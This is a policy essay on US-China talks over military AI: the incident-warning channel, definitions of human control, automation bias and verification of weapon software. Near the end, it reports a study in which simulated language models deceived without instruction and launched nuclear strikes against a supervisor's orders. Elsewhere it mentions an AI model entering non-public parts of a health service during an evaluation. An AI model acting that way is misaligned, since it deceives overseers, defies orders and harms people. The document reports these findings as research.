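The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have promised to hold talks on AI and warn each other of serious AI incidents. In a crisis, a warning helps only if one side knows when to send it and the other side answers. By early December 2026 the two governments had not published rules for sending or answering these warnings.

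### What each government has put in writing

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. According to the governments' separate accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

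A summit in Lima that November achieved more. Both governments recorded that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and for prudence in military AI. This appears to be the only understanding on military AI that both countries have put in writing. It probably changed little in practice, because neither was known to be letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But American officials can quote China's own account of the meeting if they want to hold it to that commitment.

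When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that the two governments' accounts of the summit already differed, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

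The talks began in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

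| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American technology restrictions |
| Lima summit, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington summit, September 2026: dialogue | An "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
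| Washington summit, September 2026: channel | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | In a television interview, Bessent reported an agreement on humans in military decisions | Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control |

The September texts are nearly identical, and neither mentions military AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to check any agreement that only one government has announced.

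After its numbered list, the Chinese text says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The military line is therefore separate from the AI channel, and an accident with a military drone could fall under either.

### The agreement that only Bessent has described

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

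These promises differ in scope. If an American robot boat fired on a single Chinese patrol craft without anyone's approval, that would break the first promise, but Washington could argue that one shot was neither a major action nor a major operation.

China's account is narrower in another way. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but does not mention armed forces in this connection. It also presents the idea as Xi's proposal, although it reports that the two sides "agreed" on a plan for improving relations.

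The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). According to Thorbecke (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

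Bessent may still be right. Leaders often say things in private that they leave out of communiqués, and both governments already say they want people in charge of the use of force. But a Chinese or American officer cannot follow an instruction that nobody has written down, and either government could later deny having agreed to it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A sentence on this in both countries' accounts of that meeting would settle whether they agree, though they would still have to decide what it required.

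### Whether the November round took place

There is no public sign that the dialogue due in November took place as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither appears to have reported a round of talks since. Officials may have met privately, or they may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised dialogue, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance it.

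A discussion between the two presidents would not be equivalent to talks between specialists. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Americans expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Specialists need hours for such work, and two presidents who also had to discuss trade and Taiwan could hardly have done it. China's public summary did not list these subjects, so the two sides may not have agreed on the agenda.

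A delay of a few weeks would be normal in diplomacy. It would matter more if the dialogue met only when the presidents did, because the officials who might have to handle an accident would have little chance to get to know one another.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent has said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. Some people have compared it to the Cold War's red telephone. But neither government has published what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning must do.

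The threshold is the hardest of the three to set. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, its engineers would have seen an intruder from an American network and might have suspected American intelligence. A quick explanation would have helped, but officials in Washington could reasonably have decided that an intrusion without apparent harm was not "serious". They also could not have reported it until OpenAI noticed it and told them.

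According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. LaRoche argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. Important messages could get lost among trivial ones if the threshold for giving notice is too low, but if it is too high, the first warning might come after the other side had already responded.

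Staffing matters because afternoon in Washington is the middle of the night in Beijing. The person on duty must understand the message and be able to reach someone who can order ships or aircraft to wait. So far the Treasury has led the American side, and the first round took place within trade talks. Neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry commands military forces, so a warning about a military drone could reach an official who first has to find out whom to call.

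Even a well-written warning might make things worse if the other side has no duty to answer. Suppose the Americans report that they have lost control of an armed drone near Hainan, a Chinese island with a large naval base, and China does not reply. The Americans cannot tell whether their message got through, whether Chinese officials are checking it or whether China is preparing to retaliate. A reply saying only "received, we are investigating" would confirm that the message arrived and reduce the fear of retaliation.

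### The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded

A recent incident offers a harder test of whether the talks would help. In the spring of 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the material. Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation at a late stage.

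CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources, one of whom said that the false report "almost started a war". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was bound, and the American command for the region did not immediately comment. The main story is plausible, but the claim that it almost started a war is one person's opinion.

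The incident channel did not exist at the time. The table imagines that it had, and adds a final stage that did not happen.

| Stage | What the Americans knew | What the Chinese probably knew | Could the channel have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | The answer looked credible | Nothing | No, because nobody knew of a mistake |
| Forces prepare to board | They believed the report | The shipping company knew the cargo | Possibly, if Washington had asked about it |
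| Officials find the mistake | The report was false | Perhaps that American forces were nearby | It could have explained the forces' movements |
| American sailors board the ship | They would still have believed the report | The crew would have called for help | It could have gained time to check the evidence |

At the first stage, only another American could have caught the error, for example by comparing the chatbot's answer with the original document. An incident channel is poorly suited to this kind of error, because somebody has to recognise that an incident has occurred before the channel can be used, and software that gives a confident wrong answer does not set off an alarm.

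At the second stage, Chinese officials could have asked the shipping company for its cargo records, but only if they had known the cargo was in question. Washington had strong reasons not to ask. If the report had been true, a warning would have given the crew time to throw the components overboard or head for a friendly port. American officials would also have expected China to deny the charge whether or not it was true.

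A case from 1993 suggests how such an exchange might have gone. American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, but the US Navy followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors eventually searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals, but Washington refused to apologise. The two governments could communicate easily, but they lacked a quick way to check the cargo that both would accept.

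The channel would have been most practical at the third stage. Once officials knew that the report was false, they could have told Beijing that American forces near the ship were leaving and had no hostile purpose. They would probably have preferred silence, because admitting the mistake would have been embarrassing and revealed which ships American intelligence was watching. Nobody had been hurt, so a rule that covered only serious harm would have let them stay silent.

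If the sailors had boarded, China would have called first. An American duty officer who believed the intelligence would have defended the operation. The call could still have helped if it had prompted someone to recheck the original evidence while the commander on the scene held fire. That would have required a link between the duty officer and the people running the operation, which the agreed channel does not yet appear to include.

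Beijing might also have rejected an honest explanation afterwards. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington said that its intelligence officers had used an outdated map and picked the wrong building, but many Chinese still believe the attack was deliberate. An explanation that a chatbot had misread the cargo would have met the same suspicion. The best proof would be the analyst's question and the software's reply, which an intelligence agency would be reluctant to hand over.

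The agreement Bessent described would not have prevented the operation either, because people took part throughout. An analyst used the chatbot, and officers prepared the boarding. It was also people inside the American system who stopped the operation. Having a second analyst check the analysis would guard against this kind of mistake better than a telephone line to Beijing would.

### What happened when governments used older lines

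The channel would be more useful when the side responsible for an incident, such as a runaway drone, notices it first. The best precedent is from June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier launched aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the telegraph link that Washington and Moscow had opened in 1963 to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying. Soviet warships were in the same sea, and their commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

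The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 relied less on messages between leaders. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and refrain from mock attacks, such as pointing guns at a passing ship. Under the agreement, officers from both navies also met each year to review the past year's incidents.

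Dangerous encounters became less common, although historians cannot separate the agreement's effect from that of better relations in the 1970s. The reviews largely continued when relations worsened again in the early 1980s. Rules of this kind work best when both sides want to avoid a collision, and the agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

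The American and Chinese armed forces signed an agreement on maritime safety in 1998, but it set up meetings and gave captains no rules to follow. China has often declined to talk when relations were at their worst. After the Belgrade bombing, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary just after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon.

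This pattern has several explanations. A Chinese officer may not be allowed to say anything until the Party's leaders have settled their position. Beijing also breaks off contact in protest. In August 2022, for example, it cancelled three sets of military talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists also think a reliable hotline would make American commanders bolder near China's coast.

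None of these explanations rules out a useful exchange. In September 2024 China gave the United States notice before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. A planned test gives Chinese officials time to get approval for a message, but an AI accident would not. They could solve this by approving a few standard messages in advance, such as "we have lost contact with this aircraft" or "this vessel is unarmed".

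India and Pakistan, by contrast, have a hotline between the two officers who direct their military operations, and these officers or their staffs normally speak every week. Yet India does not appear to have used it to warn Pakistan about the missile it accidentally launched in March 2022. Indian officers were probably still trying to find out what had happened, and admitting a mistake to Pakistan was politically difficult.

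The line worked better in May 2025. Indian officials said they had contacted Pakistan after their first strikes and been rebuffed. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and the two agreed to stop the fighting less than an hour and a half later. American officials had also been calling both governments, which had their own reasons to stop. The hotline let the officers settle the time of the ceasefire and pass on orders quickly, but it was not why the two governments wanted one.

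The line was working in both crises. Pakistan needed an immediate explanation in 2022, but India did not send one. A channel for AI incidents would have the same problem, because a government may need hours to learn what its software did. Governments should therefore be able to send a warning before they know the cause, and to correct the warning later without penalty.

### What experts in both countries propose

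Experts from the United States and China have been working on such problems in Track II talks since 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and security. Participants have discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how to keep people in charge of them. The two institutions have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms.

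A glossary could help in a crisis by preventing a dangerous mistranslation of a warning. Suppose Washington reported that an "autonomous" boat had stopped answering its radio. The Pentagon uses the word for weapons that choose their own targets, including some that an operator can override. In its 2022 paper on weapons, China defined autonomy as the absence of any human intervention during the whole task. A Chinese officer who applied that definition might conclude that nobody could stop the boat and decide to sink it.

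Specialists in both countries had recommended a promise on human control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi made one in Lima. It is hard to show that their advice led to the promise, since officials may have reached the same idea on their own.

In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks, The Straits Times reported. The nuclear analogy is limited because governments can count missiles but not copies of a program. It is more helpful for communication, because Washington and Moscow dealt with two of the three gaps in the present US-China channel and part of the third. The last column of the table lists possible rules for AI that neither government has proposed.

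| Gap | What Washington and Moscow did | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Agreed in 1971 to give immediate notice of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to nuclear war | Give notice when an AI system acts without orders and the other side could mistake the result for an attack |
| Staff | Agreed in 1987 to open permanent nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals | Name an office in each capital that works day and night and can reach the military command |
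| Duty to answer | Promised in 1971 to act in ways that the other side was less likely to misinterpret, but set no deadline | Acknowledge every warning within fifteen minutes, even if the facts are unclear |

The proposed threshold would cover a drone that strayed across a border and an AI model that broke into a foreign hospital's network. It would not cover the Chinese ship, because people ordered that operation. Officials could extend it to near misses caused by false AI-assisted reports, but each government would then have to trust the other to disclose mistakes that nobody else had noticed.

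Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested that technical exchanges start with limited information that does not reveal sensitive details, EconoTimes reports. For example, each navy could tell the other which lights and radio signals its robot boats use after they lose contact with their operators. This would help a captain recognise a fault without revealing how the boat finds its targets. Chan also warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

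### Whether a habit of talking is enough

Some in Washington doubt that any of this is worth pursuing. Before the May summit, the Lexington Institute's *America Holds The Advantage As Trump Meets Xi* advised the United States to "steer clear of so-called agreements" on AI with China. The record of unanswered calls supports that view. Chinese officials did not answer the telephone after an aircraft collision, and they may not answer after a software failure, when they would understand even less about what had happened.

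A channel could also do harm. China could attack a Philippine boat with a drone, falsely report a malfunction and ask the United States to show restraint while China investigated. American commanders might lose time they needed to help an ally. Even an honest report of how a drone failed could help a rival make it fail again. Leaders who have announced a hotline may also feel less pressure to fix the systems that make one necessary.

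Suspicion is just as strong in China. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed before the Washington summit that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did in the week of the Shenzhen meeting by restricting access to advanced chips. Beijing has nevertheless called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

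Supporters of the talks accept much of the sceptics' evidence, but think calls went unanswered because the two sides tried to start a conversation in the middle of a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, likewise saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

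Regular communication has practical benefits that a new hotline lacks. Washington and Moscow tested their link every hour, so they could tell a broken connection from a refusal to reply. People who exchange routine messages every week also learn what a normal one looks like. An American officer who regularly received notices of Chinese drone exercises would be quicker to see that a particular flight had not been announced, and would know whom to ask about it.

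Regular contact would also make deception a little harder. A government can already lie about a malfunction through its embassy. If each side reported accidents on an agreed form, the recipient could at least check a drone's stated position against its own radar data, and a false report would damage the sender's credibility in later incidents. Commanders could still defend a ship under attack.

But supporters of the talks sometimes expect too much of regular contact. Weekly contact between the Indian and Pakistani armies did not lead to a warning in 2022, and China has broken off regular military talks before. The Incidents at Sea reviews lasted partly because the navies ran them and their own sailors benefited. The AI dialogue, by contrast, began within trade negotiations. These are frequent, with eight rounds by September 2026, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

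The supporters still have the better argument, because the channel costs little and would not require either side to give up any weapons. But its value in a crisis is unproven, and neither military should take risks at sea assuming the other will answer.

The two governments could find out more by holding an exercise at the next round of talks. Each would receive part of the evidence about a fictional incident in which one side's drone entered the other's airspace, and the duty officers would have one hour to exchange messages. The exercise would show who answered the telephone, whether the two sides understood the same words in the same way and how long each took to reach a military commander. The governments could repeat it at night without warning the duty officers.

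## Whether a promise of human control can be defined and checked

Nearly every government in the region wants people to control military AI, but "control" can mean at least four things. A person might have to approve every strike, be able to stop a strike, set limits beforehand, or answer for the result afterwards. Governments could therefore all keep a promise of human control and still field very different weapons.

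### One attack under four rules

Suppose a frigate near a disputed reef carries twenty small armed drones for its own defence. Twenty fast boats six kilometres away turn towards it at 72 kilometres an hour and will arrive in five minutes. Some may carry explosives, and others may be fishing boats racing home before a storm. The drones' software usually tells them apart, but not always.

Suppose twenty boats are five minutes away and a rule requires an officer to approve every drone strike. If the officer studies each boat on a screen for twenty seconds, the officer can check only fifteen before they arrive. The navy could save time with a button that approves all twenty strikes at once, so the rule must specify whether one approval can cover several targets. Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone can reverse a decision. If the officer notices children on deck just after approving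 a strike, a drone without a recall function will still hit the boat.

If the rule is only that a person must be able to stop a strike, the drones attack by themselves unless the officer intervenes. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers the last kilometre in about half a minute. With all twenty attacking at once, the officer has less than two seconds to check each drone. An enemy could also jam the radio link. The drones would then have to break off and leave the frigate undefended, or continue with nobody able to stop them.

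A captain who sets limits beforehand might release the drones for ten minutes, within six kilometres of the ship, against boats approaching at more than 50 kilometres an hour. Nobody has to supervise them after that. These limits would protect a drifting trawler, but the drones could still attack a fishing boat that approached above that speed.

A rule that someone must answer for the result works only as a deterrent. A captain who expects an inquiry will think harder before releasing the drones, but the rule itself permits any use of them. In the table, the captain always answers for the result, and the crew has taken only the precautions listed in the first column.

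| How the frigate uses its drones | Approve every strike | Be able to stop a strike | Set area and time limits | Answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each strike, but nobody can recall a drone | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The drones choose targets while an officer watches and can recall them | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The drones choose targets within the captain's limits, and nobody watches | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
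| The drones choose targets with no limits and no supervision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Governments in the region mean different things by human control. China wants people to be able to suspend the autonomous weapons it considers acceptable. Australia relies heavily on decisions made before an attack, and ASEAN's defence ministers promised mainly that responsibility would never pass to machines. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could justify any of the first three uses if the attack were fast enough.

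### What American and Chinese experts mean by control

American and Chinese experts have tried to clarify such terms in unofficial talks. An American participant called the result a shared glossary, according to China Daily, but each side has written its own, and neither glossary binds a government. Brookings (2024) publishes the American definitions, and the Chinese ones began with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

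Both lists include "meaningful human control". The American experts say this requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and to know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. They also require the weapon to be well tested and the operators to be trained. The frigate's captain could meet all these requirements by setting careful limits, without approving any individual strike.

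The Chinese experts point out that the phrase is "not an official military term". They take it to mean that people confirm the critical steps, such as verifying the target, aiming at it and carrying out the strike, so the captain's limits would not be enough. Yet the same list repeats the Chinese government's description of acceptable autonomous weapons, which need only stay under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. A Chinese diplomat could use the strict meaning to criticise an American weapon and the looser one to defend a Chinese weapon.

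In *Preventing Blind Trust*, Jeong and Yeo urge the two governments to clarify the phrase together. They write that the American experts had not defined it, but the Brookings list includes a definition. The problem is that the two definitions would allow different weapons.

The experts also define "loss of control" differently, which could affect what the two governments report through their planned incident channel. The American definition covers cases where people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to pursue the goals people intended. If one of the frigate's drones hit a fishing boat by mistake but then obeyed an order to return, a Chinese officer could call this a loss of control and expect a warning. An American officer might see an ordinary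 targeting error and report nothing.

In the Chinese entry, the military lawyer Li Qiang suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. By analogy, the captain would have overall control of the drones after setting their limits, but would have effective control of the attack on a particular boat only by ordering it. Diplomats could use this distinction to specify which kind of control they are promising.

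Progress on the glossaries has been slow. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed twenty terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Governments may also prefer to leave some terms vague, because rivals can then sign the same sentence without changing their plans. But after an accident, each could sincerely accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

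### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

If software mistakes a fishing boat for a military target, requiring an officer to approve every strike protects the boat only if the officer notices the mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine "automation bias" and the tendency to reject its good advice "algorithm aversion".

Two Cold War cases show why neither trusting nor distrusting a military system is always right. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and it later emerged that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290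 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on the subject, used a simpler task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then got advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training, and they made half the advice wrong.

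People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting than none, so a short course on AI may not be enough to prepare military officers to use it. But many participants had good reason to accept help, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

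Future officers did better than the public on the same test. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Across all trials in the easier rounds, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated, using a statistical model, that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the comparison group 18.2%.

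Cadets and the public failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. These figures may overstate algorithm aversion because the study could not separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The cadets paid more attention than the public to the adviser's record. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in training. This suggests that honest information about a system's testing can help people decide when to trust it.

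Human approval is therefore a real but imperfect safeguard. Even the cadets would have followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, and officers on the frigate might follow more. People in the experiment formed their own opinion before they received the advice, whereas an officer at sea may see the software's label first. A navy would also field only software that was usually right, and an officer who has seen it label many boats correctly may hardly look at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

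The cadets' military training may not explain their advantage. They scored 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and the three years between the surveys had given everyone more experience with AI. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit and faced no danger, and experienced officers might do better than students.

The time available for each decision also matters, but accounts of real operations conflict. Jeong and Yeo repeat reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target that the Lavender system proposed. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hurried decisions were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of that level, which commanders made before operators saw any targets.

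### How experts and AI models handled a simulated crisis

Language models raise another problem because they can recommend a whole course of action. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a war game set near the Taiwan Strait. An American aircraft-carrier group faces many small boats from China's maritime militia. Teams advise the president on how to respond and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second part, the president has used the weapon regardless of their advice, and a misfire has caused casualties among the militia.

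The researchers ran the game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a statistically detectable effect on the experts' choices. This should worry anyone who relies on human judgement as a safeguard, because a good decision about the weapon depended on these facts. But with only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect.

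Three OpenAI models then played separate games, each simulating whole teams of advisers. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, so officers who asked them about it might have received more favourable advice than human experts would give.

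Instructions and role descriptions did not reliably control the models. The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese boats. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no detectable difference. A real commander who wanted several independent opinions could therefore have received the same opinion from every adviser.

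Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study that found more serious problems in somewhat newer models. Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. In the simulations, models used deception without being instructed to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

All these models are now old, and a simulation cannot show how a model would behave inside a real command system. Armed forces also cannot assume that a more capable model will behave more like their own experts, since GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did. They would have to repeat such tests with every model they adopt and after every major update.

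### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Checking whether another government has kept its promise is a separate problem. With missiles, inspectors could rely on physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Governments also used satellites to watch for violations.

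An inspector aboard a frigate could count its drones but not see whether their software waits for a human order. Even if the inspector examined the software, the crew could replace it after the visit. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile. A thorough inspection would also expose secrets. If Chinese inspectors learned which features the drones use to recognise a hostile boat, China could disguise its boats accordingly.

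Lamberth and Scharre consider some technical remedies. A device on each drone could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, but a harmless update just before a crisis might then look like preparation for an attack. A manufacturer could instead build the permitted software into a chip that nobody can rewrite. That would make cheating harder, but the navy could not fix a fault without replacing the chip. Inspectors would also still need to check that the drone had no second computer.

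Governments could also base a ban on features they can see. Some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads, because inspectors would have struggled to tell which ones were nuclear. By the same logic, governments worried about autonomous swarms could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Such a ban would be easier to check, but governments would have to give up far more. Pakistan and the Philippines, for example, would lose cheap remotely piloted weapons that might help them against stronger neighbours.

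The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Members have argued for decades over how to check compliance, partly because the same research can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Good tools for checking compliance do not guarantee political support for a treaty. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

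Some limits on AI would be easier to verify. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments could locate and monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing large groups of chips only in monitored facilities. The threshold is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The researchers want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses people at every mental task, so their plan addresses training. The plan would not reveal whether a finished weapon waits for a human order, because running a trained model usually takes far less computing power than training it.

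### What the proposed checks could show

No available method can prove that another country keeps its weapons under human control. Some methods could still provide useful evidence, as long as governments understand how a rival might evade them.

| Method | What it could show | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test procedures | Which failures a navy looks for before it fields a weapon | Test one version and field another |
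| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone altered a weapon's records after an incident | Record false information from the start, or refuse to open the log |
| Published doctrine | What commanders are supposed to do | Use vague language, issue secret orders or change the rules in wartime |
| A promise limited to nuclear use | That leaders publicly accept the principle | Keep a person at the last step while software shapes the decision |
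| Rules on visible behaviour | Whether a crewless craft obeys an agreed rule at sea or in the air | Obey in peacetime and load different software for war |

As a modest start, two navies could exchange their procedures for testing what a drone does when it loses its radio link, without revealing how it recognises targets. They could also invite each other to watch a demonstration. This could expose a danger that one side had overlooked, though it would not prove that every drone behaves the same way. The navies would probably withhold their detailed results because a rival could exploit them.

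A tamper-evident log would be more useful after an accident. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing one entry would change all the codes that follow. If the frigate's government sent the latest code to a neutral office every day, it could not secretly rewrite earlier entries. The code alone would not reveal what the log contained.

Suppose one of the drones then sank a fishing boat. The government could open the relevant log entries to show whether an officer had approved the strike and how long the decision took. Twenty approvals in four seconds would suggest that nobody had looked at the boats. But the log would contain only what the software recorded, and a dishonest government could program the software to record an approval that never happened. Even an honest government might refuse to open the log. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want governments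 to agree in advance which code, data and logs they would share.

Published doctrine gives a country's own officers, lawmakers and journalists a standard for judging its armed forces. This works best where they can criticise the armed forces openly, so publication would reveal more about Japan or the United States than about China. It could also expose procedures that instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, a danger that Kahn and colleagues warn about. Training cannot remove this danger, because a careful officer who followed such procedures would still make mistakes.

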